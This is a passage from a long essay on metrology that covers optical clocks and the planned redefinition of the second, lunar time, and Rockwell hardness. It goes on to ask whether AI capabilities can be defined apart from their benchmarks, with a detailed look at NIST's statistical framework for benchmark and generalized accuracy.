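Tal replies that metrologists correct the rules and the clocks against each other over time. They apply a rule, look at the remaining discrepancies, and revise either the rule or the apparatus. If the clocks behaved erratically enough, no choice of weights would make the discrepancies small. The fountains also provide an outside check, since their corrections come from physics and not from the average. For years the average drifted slowly relative to the fountains, partly because BIPM's predictions assumed that each clock ran at a constant rate, whereas hydrogen masers change their rate as they age. BIPM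 changed the prediction method in 2011.

This answers the objection for the average, but it is less convincing for an error that all the fountains share. Such an error, like the thermal shift, can persist through many rounds of mutual correction until someone improves the theory or builds a different kind of clock.

### Clocks that are better than the definition

Newer optical clocks work on the same principle as a fountain, but use a laser instead of microwaves and atoms such as strontium or ytterbium. The frequency of the strontium transition is about 429 terahertz, nearly 47 000 times that of caesium. If physicists can locate the centres of both peaks to within the same fraction of a hertz, the relative uncertainty is smaller for strontium by that factor.

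More than 50 optical clocks are running or under development, according to Dimarcq and Tavella, and the best have uncertainties below one part in 10¹⁸. One part in 10¹⁸ is about 3 nanoseconds in a century.

Physicists can know this even though caesium defines the second and is a hundred times less certain, because they can compare two optical clocks without using seconds. A special laser called a frequency comb lets them measure the ratio of the two frequencies, which is a pure number. They need caesium only to state a frequency in hertz. The strontium frequency is then uncertain by about 2 parts in 10¹⁶, or 0.09 hertz, however good the strontium clock is.

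Optical clocks already help correct TAI under this limitation. The CIPM recommends frequencies for several optical transitions, so laboratories can use those transitions as secondary realizations of the second. Paris Observatory's *Optical clocks steering TAI* (2026) describes a strontium clock that calibrated the time scale for a year from April 2025 with a total uncertainty of about 2 parts in 10¹⁶.

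Better lasers have not required a new definition of the metre since 1983, because the definition uses the speed of light and doesn't depend on a particular laser. The definition of the second doesn't depend on any individual clock, but it does depend on caesium. Better clocks based on other atoms can therefore realize the second only as accurately as they can be compared with caesium. The General Conference has to change the definition to make full use of them.

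The pressure to redefine the second comes mainly from metrologists. Dimarcq, who chairs the time committee, said users had no urgent need for a new definition, according to CIPM's *Session II of the 114th meeting* (2025). The other units don't need one either, since realizations of the kilogram, for example, are uncertain by about one part in 10⁸.

### Conditions for a new second

In 2022 the General Conference asked for a proposed choice of atom by 2026 and for the steps needed to adopt a new definition in 2030, in CGPM's *Resolution 5* (2022). The time committee's roadmap sets mandatory criteria for the change:

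| Criterion | Target |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty of individual optical clocks | below 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Confirmation by comparing clocks | below 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Continuity with the caesium second | within 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Regular contributions to TAI | five optical clocks at 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Lasting methods for comparing distant clocks | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Knowledge of gravity at each clock | sufficient for these comparisons |
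| Room for more accurate realizations later | yes |
| Access to the new realization for users | yes |

The gravity criterion is harder to meet than it looks, because an error of 5 parts in 10¹⁸ corresponds to a height difference of less than five centimetres. Laboratories in different countries therefore need to know their relative heights, in terms of gravity, to about that accuracy.

In October 2025, Dimarcq and Tavella considered even the most mature candidates quite far from meeting the criteria. No two laboratories had compared clocks of the same type with an uncertainty below 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, and some comparisons had produced noticeable inconsistencies. The field has progressed since the roadmap began. *Development of a Second ¹⁷¹Yb⁺ Ion Optical Clock at NPL*, from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, reports measurement uncertainties of 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ in comparisons with a strontium clock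 on site and with other European optical clocks. A small uncertainty makes small disagreements between clocks detectable, but it does not show that the clocks agree.

The committee also disagrees about what kind of definition to adopt. The simplest option is to fix the frequency of a single optical transition, as the present definition does for caesium. Another is to fix a weighted geometric mean of several frequencies. With strontium (Sr) and ytterbium (Yb) at equal weight, this would be

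N = √(ν_Sr × ν_Yb) ≈ 471.66 terahertz

No atom has a transition at this frequency. A laboratory with only a strontium clock would rearrange the equation:

ν_Sr = N × √(ν_Sr / ν_Yb)

It would take the ratio from other laboratories' measurements, and half of the ratio's relative uncertainty would carry over to its second. Even a perfect strontium clock would therefore not realize the unit exactly. But the definition would depend less on one atom, which another might soon surpass.

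One version of this option would allow the atoms or their weights to change later under rules agreed in advance. The definition itself would then include some of the flexibility that other units have in the mise en pratique. Metrologists could adopt better clocks without waiting for a new definition, but the exact meaning of "second" would depend on which weights were in force.

A third option, to fix another fundamental constant, is unrealistic for now because physicists don't know the candidate constants accurately enough. By autumn 2025 the committee had shortlisted four possibilities without ranking them. The choice may not depend on accuracy alone. Ongoing historical research that Mileti presented at a *Special Session* (2026) on the redefinition suggests that the choice of caesium in 1967 also depended on institutional negotiations and strategic concerns.

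The 28th General Conference met at Versailles from 13 to 15 October 2026, and the caesium definition remains in force. Xinhua's *La CGPM décide de mettre en œuvre un UTC continu à partir de 2027* (2026) reports that the delegates voted to end leap seconds from 20 May 2027, which changes the time scale but not the unit. They also discussed the future redefinition and a time scale for the Moon, according to a Chinese news report, *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒* (罗, 2026). In 2025 the time committee had proposed a draft resolution on the second that did not name an atom for the new definition. Under that draft, the CIPM would work towards consensus and aim for a proposal, with a starting date, at the next Conference in 2030.

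### One time for the Moon

Space agencies planning missions to the Moon need a common time there. Gravity is weaker on the Moon, so a clock on its surface gains about 56 microseconds a day on one at sea level on Earth. Light travels 17 kilometres in 56 microseconds, so UTC is unsuitable for accurate lunar navigation. Both clocks realize the same second, but their counts drift apart.

Scientists mostly favour a time scale defined for the Moon's centre, because it would not require rescaling the masses and distances of bodies in the solar system. Some space agencies prefer one defined near the surface, where their equipment will be. According to CIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting* (2026), a workshop in Vienna in February 2026 did not settle the question, but participants agreed that a surface time scale would need a conventional value for lunar gravity, based on recognized measurements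 and not set by the first mission to land.

Several agencies expect to run their own clocks, and they have proposed that BIPM coordinate the results as it does for UTC. In June 2026 the CIPM therefore changed a few words in the draft resolution for the General Conference. Under the new wording, BIPM and the national institutes would be asked to support "the realizations of the lunar reference time scale". The committee explained that there can be several realizations, but all of them must realize a single scale. At the time, nobody had agreed on where the scale should be defined, and there were no clocks on the Moon to realize it.

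## Rockwell hardness, and whether an AI capability can be defined apart from its test

Laboratories can realize each of the units described so far in more than one way. Rockwell hardness, which factories use to check metals, has only one method because it is a *method-defined quantity*, which exists only as the outcome of a prescribed procedure. An AI benchmark score may also be a method-defined quantity.

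### A number from two depths

Stanley Rockwell worked at a ball-bearing factory in 1919, when he invented a quick way to test the steel rings in which the balls run. Low (2001), in *Rockwell Hardness Measurement of Metallic Materials*, describes how the test works today. A machine presses an *indenter*, either a diamond cone or a small ball, into the metal. On the C scale, which is for hard steels, the test has three steps:

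1. The machine presses the diamond in with a preliminary force of 10 kilograms-force (kgf), about 98 newtons, and measures its depth.
2. It raises the force to 150 kgf and holds it for a few seconds.
3. It goes back to 10 kgf and measures the depth again.

If h is the difference between the two depths in millimetres, the hardness is

HRC = 100 − h / 0.002

A diamond that ends up 0.080 millimetres deeper gives a hardness of 60 HRC, and each point corresponds to 2 micrometres of depth. The constants are arbitrary, but they produce a convenient range of numbers in which harder metals score higher.

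Other combinations of indenter and force make up other scales. ASTM, an American standards body, defines 30 of them, including these:

| Scale | Indenter | Preliminary force (kgf) | Total force (kgf) | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Diamond cone | 10 | 60 | Carbides, thin steel |
| D | Diamond cone | 10 | 100 | Thin or case-hardened steel |
| C | Diamond cone | 10 | 150 | Steel, hard cast iron, titanium |
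| B | Ball, 1.588 mm | 10 | 100 | Copper alloys, soft steel, aluminium |
| 15N | Diamond cone | 3 | 15 | Thinner sheet and surface layers |

The A, D and C scales differ only in the total force, and the D and B scales differ only in the indenter. The same steel can correctly measure 60 on the C scale and about 81 on the A scale, because the A scale's lighter force drives the same diamond less than half as deep.

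Each Rockwell scale measures a different quantity, because metals respond differently to a change of force or indenter. ASTM therefore publishes separate hardness conversion tables for different families of metal, whereas feet convert to metres by the same factor whatever the object is made of. Two alloys could even swap places in a ranking when the tester switches scales.

According to Low, nobody can measure Rockwell hardness by an independent method, and there is no natural object to use as a reference. The test is still useful because it is fast and cheap, and its results correlate with properties engineers care about, such as tensile strength and resistance to wear.

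### How laboratories agree on hardness

The international definition of the C scale, BIPM's *Rockwell Hardness HRC Scale Definition*, is a table of machine settings. The diamond cone has an angle of 120° and a rounded tip with a radius of 200 micrometres. The machine holds the total force of 1470.9975 newtons for 5 seconds. Near the end of loading, the diamond sinks at an average of 30 micrometres per second. After returning to the preliminary force, the machine waits 4 seconds before the second measurement. The test takes place at 23 °C.

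The timings matter because metal keeps yielding under a constant force, quickly at first and then more slowly. A longer hold therefore makes a deeper dent and gives a lower hardness number.

*Developing definitions of conventional hardness tests for use by National Metrology Institutes* (Low, Germak and colleagues, 2021) describes how an international working group chose these values. The group debated whether to adopt some timings that would have given more stable results but fell outside the limits of the industrial standards. A steadier technique simply improves a length measurement, but these timings would have changed the quantity being measured, and national values would no longer have matched what factories measure. The group stayed within the industrial limits and chose the longest holds they allow.

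Better lasers led to a new mise en pratique for the metre without changing its definition. Low and colleagues, by contrast, expect the definitions of hardness to change as the test methods improve.

Hardness values reach factories through a calibration chain like the kilogram's. A national laboratory builds a reference machine to the definition and uses it to measure metal blocks, which serve as transfer standards. Every test leaves a dent, so nobody can measure the same spot twice, and hardness varies slightly across a block.

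When NIST issued its first C-scale blocks in 1998, its scale differed from the one American industry had been using, especially for the hardest steels. Some users had to buy a new diamond indenter before their machines would pass a check against the new blocks. There was then no agreed international definition and no independent method, so NIST could not show that industry's scale was further from some true hardness than its own.

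National laboratories also disagreed with each other. *Evolutions in Hardness Scales Definition* (Barbato, Germak and colleagues, 2003) reviews comparisons in which results stayed within 0.5 HRC, or one micrometre of depth, either way when the laboratories shared an indenter and used similar timings. The differences grew when each laboratory used its own diamond indenter. *Establishing a common Rockwell hardness scale using geometrically calibrated standard diamond indenters* reports a variation of about 0.9 HRC between national indenters and gives two main causes. Laboratories used different test cycles, which they could fix by agreeing on one, and their diamonds had slightly different shapes, which had to be measured better.

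The second cause shows that even hardness has a definition that laboratories can realize well or badly. No real diamond has exactly the prescribed shape, and a laboratory can estimate how much the error matters. But all the machines use the same method, so their agreement is weak evidence about anything beyond the procedure.

For the scales that use a ball, the definition may come to depend on particular objects. The ball flattens slightly under load, by an amount that depends on its material, and the working group has not decided how to specify that material. One suggestion is to keep a large stockpile of balls, which would then be the definition, as the cylinder at Sèvres was for the kilogram.

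Low also reports that some equipment makers believe most American machines would fail a full check of their parts, because technicians have adjusted one part to offset an error in another. Such a machine gives the right values on the reference blocks but may give wrong ones on other metals or at other hardness levels. AI testers would run a similar risk if they adjusted a benchmark until a few well-known models got the expected scores.

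### Bridgman's operationism

In 1927 the American physicist Percy Bridgman argued that every scientific concept is tied to its method of measurement in this way. "We mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations," he wrote, and the view became known as *operationism* or operationalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces it partly to his laboratory, where he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. All existing gauges failed at those pressures, so he had to invent new ways to measure pressure before he could state what he had reached.

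Bridgman's main example was length. People measure a room with a ruler but measure the distance to the Moon by timing light. He thought that these are, strictly, two concepts and should have two names. He allowed a shared name if the methods gave the same numbers wherever both could be used, but he regarded this as a practical convenience.

Philosophers raised two standard objections. Donald Gillies pointed out that if a method defines a concept, the method is automatically valid, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is. Carl Hempel objected that science would break up into endless concepts of length and temperature, whereas one of its aims is to connect phenomena through a few general laws. Those laws can also give scientists reason to correct the original method, as happened when they stopped defining temperature by the mercury thermometer.

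Hempel's objection applies well to length. The theory of light explains why a laser pulse and an interferometer measure the same quantity, and laboratories can check the two against each other. No comparable theory provides a second way to measure a Rockwell C number, so Bridgman's account fits Rockwell hardness.

Bridgman's requirement that scientists demonstrate that two methods measure the same thing, and not assume it from the shared name, also survives the objections. By the 1950s, psychologists had adopted a milder operationism, in which one concept could have several measurement procedures, all of them provisional. They also developed the idea of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is supposed to measure, which researchers now apply to AI.

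### Is a benchmark score like hardness?

Suppose an AI model answers 83 per cent of the questions correctly on one reasoning benchmark and 61 per cent on another. If reasoning is like length, the gap needs an explanation. One of the tests may be faulty, or they may cover different kinds of reasoning, and someone should find out which, as PTB did when its silicon spheres gave a low value for the kilogram. If reasoning is like hardness, the gap needs no explanation, because the two scores are on different scales, just as the same steel can be 60 on the C scale and 81 on the A scale.

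This is the main objection to comparing AI evaluation with the SI. On this view, there is no capability separate from the benchmark that another test could also realize. The score could still help track progress or predict how well a model will do some job. But nobody could infer from it that the model "can reason", except as shorthand for doing well on that test.

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) raise a related objection to the most ambitious benchmarks, which researchers treat as measures of progress towards general ability. The title alludes to a Sesame Street book about a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. A finite test set can't represent general ability, just as a museum can't hold everything. A representative sample requires a rule for which tasks belong to the population, and "everything" doesn't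 supply one.

The objection is weaker for narrow tasks. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) credits Raji and colleagues with showing that public contests on shared data advanced well-defined problems such as speech recognition and machine translation. The trouble began when researchers used the same format to support claims about general capability.

Saxon and colleagues go further and doubt that people can usefully measure even "reasoning" or "common sense" in the abstract. To show that a test measures a capability, one would have to show that nothing can pass the test without that capability, which may be impossible. Their example is an exam on which a diligent scholar and an answer key would both score 100 per cent, even though the answer key lacks the scholar's knowledge.

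The example also suggests a remedy, which is to set a second exam with new questions on the same syllabus. This would distinguish the scholar from the answer key, because only the scholar should do about as well as before. It only works if the syllabus exists separately from the first exam.

Saxon and colleagues acknowledge that a model's score on a narrow benchmark often predicts its score on similar test sets for the same task. Researchers rely on this so much that they may take an unexpected gap between the scores as a sign that the model saw the original questions in training. This counts against the comparison with hardness, but not decisively. Within one family of metals, C-scale values also predict A-scale values, but only through a conversion table, which two realizations of one definition shouldn't need.

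### Defining the job

Saxon and colleagues would rather measure performance in particular settings. They discuss an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a bereavement discount the airline didn't offer, a promise a Canadian court made the airline keep. General benchmarks would probably not have predicted this failure, but a test built around the airline's policy could have caught it. In such a test, an expert writes the rules the chatbot must obey. A second AI model then plays difficult customers, such as a child playing pranks or an angry, stranded traveller, and software checks the chatbot's replies against the rules.

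Although Saxon and colleagues don't describe it in these terms, this comes close to separating a definition from its realization. The policy defines success without reference to any particular conversation, and testers can generate new conversations at any time. But the policy doesn't determine which customers will call. If a single program generates all of them, the kind of difficult customer it produces becomes part of the quantity being measured, as the shape of the diamond does in hardness. A second team would have to build its own generator from the same description to find out how much this matters.

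### Defining the capability

Others think a capability can be defined in general terms. Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model has the capability to do something if, roughly, it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs, and they take no position on whether models are agents. The condition matters because a model can fail for reasons unrelated to the capability. For example, a chatbot that refuses to write a fraudulent email may still be able to write one.

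They distinguish the capability from what they call an *operationalisation construct*, which consists of a way to produce test questions and a rule for what counts as success. Their example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One could test this ability by showing him a set of vases and comparing his verdicts with the known answers, or by asking him to list the features that give a forgery away. Agreement between the two tests, which psychologists call *convergent validity*, is some reason to trust both. A test with vases from the Yuan dynasty would be relevant only if Yuan and Ming vases are similar enough.

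Another of their examples, adding two positive two-digit integers, shows how well the separation can work. There are 90 such integers, so there are 8100 ordered pairs. Anyone can list the whole task population and compute the right answers. Two teams working independently could each draw 500 pairs at random and could reasonably expect similar scores.

Deciding whether a film review is positive or negative is already harder to specify. Suppose a model is right about 95 per cent of reviews of romantic comedies and 85 per cent of all others. It would score 90 per cent on a test with equal numbers of each, and 93 per cent on a website where four in five reviews are of romantic comedies. Both figures are correct, because "classifying film reviews" doesn't specify the mix of genres, just as "the length of this rod" doesn't specify the temperature. Harding and Sharadin recommend matching the test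 to the conditions in which people will use the model. That makes the result more relevant, but each use then has its own measurand.

The condition "if it tried" raises a different problem, because a wrong answer may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the prompt failed to bring it out. Physicists can calculate how far a real caesium atom departs from the ideal one in the definition of the second, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of how much a poor prompt lowers a score. They can try other prompts and take the best score as a lower limit on what the model can do.

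### What benchmark makers do in practice

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often benchmark makers define what they are measuring. They searched 46,114 papers from leading AI and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024 and kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed list of questions about each paper.

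The review separates the *phenomenon*, such as multi-step mathematical reasoning, from the *task* and the *metric*, such as answering school word problems and counting exact matches, much as metrology separates a definition from its realization. Of the 445 papers, 78.2 per cent defined their phenomenon. The reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the phenomenon, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. That leaves about 180 benchmarks, or 41 per cent of the total, with a widely accepted definition.

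| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Took at least some questions from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Compared results with benchmarks of similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Chose at least some questions at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

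These figures are approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The sample also leaves out tests that companies or governments published elsewhere or kept private.

A definition in the paper also doesn't guarantee that anyone could build a second test from it. "The ability to draw conclusions from given information" would count as a definition of reasoning, but two teams could write very different questions to fit it, so the choice of questions would largely define the capability. Bean and colleagues give the example of exams that forbid calculators and therefore use numbers that are easy to handle. A benchmark built from such exams may not show how a model handles awkward numbers. The test set adds a restriction to easy numbers that isn't part of the phrase "mathematical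 reasoning".

### Calls for a metrology of AI

Several researchers have asked for AI evaluation to become more like metrology. In *Metrology for AI* (2019), Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo treat a benchmark dataset as an instrument and want researchers to report its precision and its resolution, the smallest difference it can detect. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, calls for better metrology so that measurements of risk are precise and repeatable. Saxon and colleagues want a separate profession of "model metrologists" because they think the people who build AI models should not also be the main builders of the tests.

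All of this would be worth having, but none of it requires a definition of the quantity apart from the test. A good Rockwell machine is also precise and repeatable and has a known resolution.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, comes closer. Perrier thinks ordinary metrology is enough for hardware, since an AI system's power consumption can be traced to SI units. For capabilities, Perrier distinguishes an instrument's *indication*, such as a raw benchmark score, from the measurement *outcome*, the capability inferred from such scores with a statistical model. This distinction makes a score evidence about the capability rather than the capability itself.

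The inferred capability still depends on which tests supplied the scores. If every reasoning benchmark consists of short puzzles, a statistical model will extract whatever helps with short puzzles, and calling the result "reasoning" doesn't make it cover long arguments. Perrier partly accepts this, and holds that what counts as AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales that people choose, a position Bridgman could have agreed with.

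Perrier also warns that there may be no single scale. If one model is better at proofs and another at estimation, neither can be called "better at mathematics" until someone decides how much each skill counts. Low and colleagues describe hardness as an *ordinal* quantity, meaning that its values can be ranked but the gaps between them can't be compared, and a broad AI capability might not allow even a ranking.

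So these proposals are for better instruments, better statistics or more independent testers. None would base AI measurement on a separate definition accompanied by a document on how to realize it.

### Three conditions for separating a capability from its test

The argument over whether capabilities are "real" may never end, but a more practical question can be settled case by case. A capability, or a task population, can be separated from its test set if three conditions hold:

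1. Someone has stated the definition without naming the test set.
2. There are at least two independent ways to realize it.
3. There is a reason, known in advance, to expect the results to agree.

The metre meets all three conditions. The Rockwell C scale has a written definition that names no particular machine, but that definition is the test procedure itself, and there is no second way to measure it. Two-digit addition meets all three conditions, while "general ability" fails the first because nobody has said what it includes.

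A simple way to check the first condition for an AI benchmark is to give the description to people who have never seen the questions and ask them to write a new set. If they have to look at the old questions to know what to write, the description is incomplete.

Independence is hard to achieve because many benchmarks reuse older material. Two test sets that share a source can agree because they share its faults, as can results from silicon spheres that rely on the same measurement of the lattice spacing. Tests are more independent if different people write the questions, use different sources, and score the answers with different software. A different kind of test, such as asking Kevin to explain how he spots a forgery, would provide even stronger evidence.

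The third condition determines how to interpret a disagreement between scores. Two random samples of questions from one population should give similar scores, and statistics can predict how similar. No such prediction is possible if the two sets share only the label "reasoning", so when a model scores 83 on one and 61 on the other, nobody can tell whether a test is faulty or the two measure different things.

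## A set of questions and the population it stands for: the NIST model

NIST, the American institute whose Kibble balance contributes to the kilogram, also evaluates AI systems. In February 2026 it published NIST AI 800-3, a statistical framework for analysing their test results. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separate two quantities that testers usually report as one percentage:

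- *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the fixed questions in the test set.
- *Generalized accuracy* is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

NIST's own summary, *New Report*, calls the larger set a *superpopulation*, another name for a task population. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a separate draft on how to run the test.

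### One score, two uncertainties

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Let pᵢ be its chance of answering question i correctly. On a test of n questions,

benchmark accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Generalized accuracy is the average of p over the whole superpopulation, including questions that nobody has written yet:

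generalized accuracy = E(p)

The share of correct answers in an ordinary run estimates both benchmark accuracy and accuracy on the population of questions the benchmark stands for. Luck may raise or lower that share, either because the model has a good or bad run or because the test happens to contain easy or hard questions. Only the luck of the run matters for benchmark accuracy, because a test with other questions would be a different benchmark.

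Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out how the two kinds of luck combine. Let V be the variance of p from one question to another, W the average variance of the answers to a single question, and K the number of times the model answers each question. The squared standard uncertainties are then

u²(benchmark) = W / (nK)

u²(generalized) = V / n + W / (nK)

Repeating the test can make W/(nK) arbitrarily small but does not change V/n, which shrinks only when questions are added. Generalized accuracy is therefore the less certain of the two unless every question is equally hard for the model.

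### An example with 198 questions

GPQA-Diamond, one of the tests in NIST's study, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of them right and gives exactly the same answers every time. Each p is then either 0 or 1, and W is zero. Its benchmark accuracy is 80 per cent, with no sampling error at all. For generalized accuracy, V is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and

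u = √(0.16 / 198) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 times as far in each direction, so the model's generalized accuracy is 80 per cent, give or take 5.6 points.

A second model has an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly. After one run its standard uncertainty is also 2.8 points, but all of it comes from chance variation in its answers. After 100 runs the uncertainty falls to 0.28 points for both kinds of accuracy. A single score of 80 per cent can't distinguish the two models, so testers have to ask each question more than once to tell them apart.

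Real models fall somewhere in between. Miller's example is a model for which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V 1/12 and W 1/6. On 198 questions, it would have these 95 per cent intervals:

| Runs of each question | Benchmark accuracy, in points | Generalized accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.7 | ±7.0 |
| 2 | ±4.0 | ±5.7 |
| 6 | ±2.3 | ±4.6 |
| 100 | ±0.6 | ±4.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±4.0 |

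Testers can also reduce the randomness by lowering a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Miller advises against this. On true-or-false questions, the model in the table would then always give its more likely answer, so every p would become 0 or 1 and V would triple to 1/4. One run would give the benchmark accuracy exactly, but the interval for generalized accuracy would stay at ±7.0 points no matter how many times testers repeated the test.

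All these intervals assume that the average of many independent results follows a bell-shaped curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators shouldn't rely on this with fewer than a few hundred questions, and GPQA-Diamond, with 198, is close to that threshold. The assumption does little harm at a score of 80 per cent, where the usual formula gives an interval of 74.4 to 85.6 per cent and the Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from 73.9 to 85.0. But for a model that gets 196 questions right, the usual formula gives an upper limit of 100.4 per cent.

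### When a lead disappears

Suppose model A gets 160 of the 198 questions right, model B gets 150, and both give the same answers every time. A's benchmark accuracy is certainly higher, by 5.1 points. How strongly this suggests that A would also do better on similar questions depends on how often the two models' results differ. Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and calculating the uncertainty from those differences.

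| Questions only A gets right | Questions only B gets right | A's lead in generalized accuracy, in points (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 12 | −0.7 to +10.8 |
| 12 | 2 | +1.4 to +8.7 |

A leads by ten questions in both rows. With 22 and 12, the interval includes zero, so B could be the better model on the superpopulation, but with 12 and 2, A's lead is too consistent to be explained by the choice of questions. If a tester knew only the two total scores and combined their uncertainties in quadrature, the interval would be ±8.1 points around the lead in both rows, and the lead would not be significant in either.

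NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough for checking a developer's published score, but a laboratory choosing a model to answer its own chemistry questions needs something closer to generalized accuracy.

### How the mixed model works

Keller and colleagues recommend estimating generalized accuracy with a *generalized linear mixed model*, a standard tool in other fields that few AI evaluators use. The simplest version has three parts:

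1. Each AI model has an ability, a.
2. Each question has a difficulty, d. The statistician treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell-shaped curve and estimates its width from the data.
3. A link function turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a chance of success, p.

A common link is the logarithm of the odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. The link keeps every chance between 0 and 100 per cent, and it makes the same gap in ability count for less on questions that are very easy:

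| Question | Difficulty | Chance for a model with ability 2 | Chance for a model with ability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 98% | 95% |
| Middling | 0 | 88% | 73% |
| Hard | 2 | 50% | 27% |

A computer finds the abilities and the spread of difficulties that best fit all the right and wrong answers. It then calculates a model's generalized accuracy by averaging its chance of success over the whole curve of difficulties, not just the questions on the test. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, the two models in the table have generalized accuracies of about 78 and 65 per cent.

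This simplest version assumes that a question that is hard for one model is hard for all of them, which is only roughly true. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that differences between questions accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance in the average score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Another 10.5 per cent arose because some questions suited some models better than others. A statistician can add a term for this, but then has more to estimate.

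### Results from 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond; BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, which covers several languages. They also ran simulations, in which the right answer is known.

The usual method calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. For benchmark accuracy, this made the intervals much too wide, because it included variation from the choice of questions as well as variation between runs. For generalized accuracy, the usual intervals were valid, and running each question several times narrowed them. The mixed model narrowed them further and gave similar estimates of accuracy. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, and NIST endorses the method only when the model is well specified. It adds that evaluators can check some of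 the assumptions against the data, and that no single formula suits every evaluation.

The NIST model also estimates how hard each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry was harder for the 22 models than physics or biology. Questions that their writers had labelled as hard for undergraduates, hard for graduate students or expert level all had about the same median difficulty for the models, and the undergraduate group had the widest spread. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people.

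If either explanation is right, a second team would have trouble building a matching test. Telling them to write a certain number of questions at each level would do little to control how hard the new test was for a model.

Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard show why separating V from W is useful. A group of the tested models averaged about 83 per cent on both "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. On the penguin task, their results varied more between questions than on the fallacies task, but less between repeated runs of the same question. Repeated runs would therefore improve the estimate more on the fallacies task, while new questions would help more on the penguin task.

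### Older versions of the same idea

For decades, educational testers have treated test questions as a sample. According to the textbook chapter *The "New Psychometrics"*, classical test theory assumes that the items on a test are a random sample from a domain of relevant items. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, extends this idea to the other conditions of testing that might have been different, such as the examiner or the day.

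Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, illustrates this with an invented writing test. Each person answers three essay prompts, and two raters mark every essay. One investigator, Smith, wants to know how well people would write on any suitable prompt, marked by any suitable rater. Another, Jones, would keep the same three prompts and change only the raters. From the same data, Smith gets a standard error of 0.35 and Jones gets about 0.22. Jones's error is smaller because his question is narrower, and he can't infer how people would do on other prompts. Smith's figure corresponds to generalized accuracy and Jones's to benchmark accuracy.

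Brennan adds that investigators decide which prompts and raters are admissible. Smith might accept only college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters, while someone else might prefer high school teachers. This differs greatly from the SI, where the General Conference defines each unit for everyone. Two AI laboratories can both report generalized accuracy but have different populations in mind.

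The nearest counterpart in AI to a unit's written definition is what *Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020) calls an *intensional* description of a language task, which states in words how the output should relate to the input. An *extensional* description is the dataset of examples. "Describe the image" is an intensional description, and a dataset can match it badly even if every example is correct. For example, if all the images show giraffes, the dataset represents the task of describing giraffes.

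Schlangen would check a dataset by verifying that its answers are correct under the task description and by arguing that its examples represent the task well. He also suggests removing information that the task should require, to see whether models still succeed. Early datasets of questions about images failed this check, because models could do well on them without seeing the images.

*Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) extends Schlangen's distinction to machine learning in general, but not everyone has adopted it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the European Commission, describes a task as "extensionally defined through one or more datasets". Under that definition, a new dataset could change the task, much as a new cylinder would once have changed the kilogram.

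### What counts as a similar question?

The interval of ±5.6 points is correct if the 198 questions are independent random draws from the superpopulation, which they are not. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specialists wrote 448 questions, and that the Diamond set keeps only those that both expert checkers answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. On the full set, experts averaged 65 per cent, and non-experts averaged 34 per cent with more than half an hour per question and free use of the web.

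To be similar to a Diamond question, a new chemistry question from a specialist would therefore have to pass the same filter, with equally able checkers and an equally helpful web. The two experts who checked each Diamond question scored 100 per cent on the set by construction. Because some questions passed by luck, new experts would presumably do worse.

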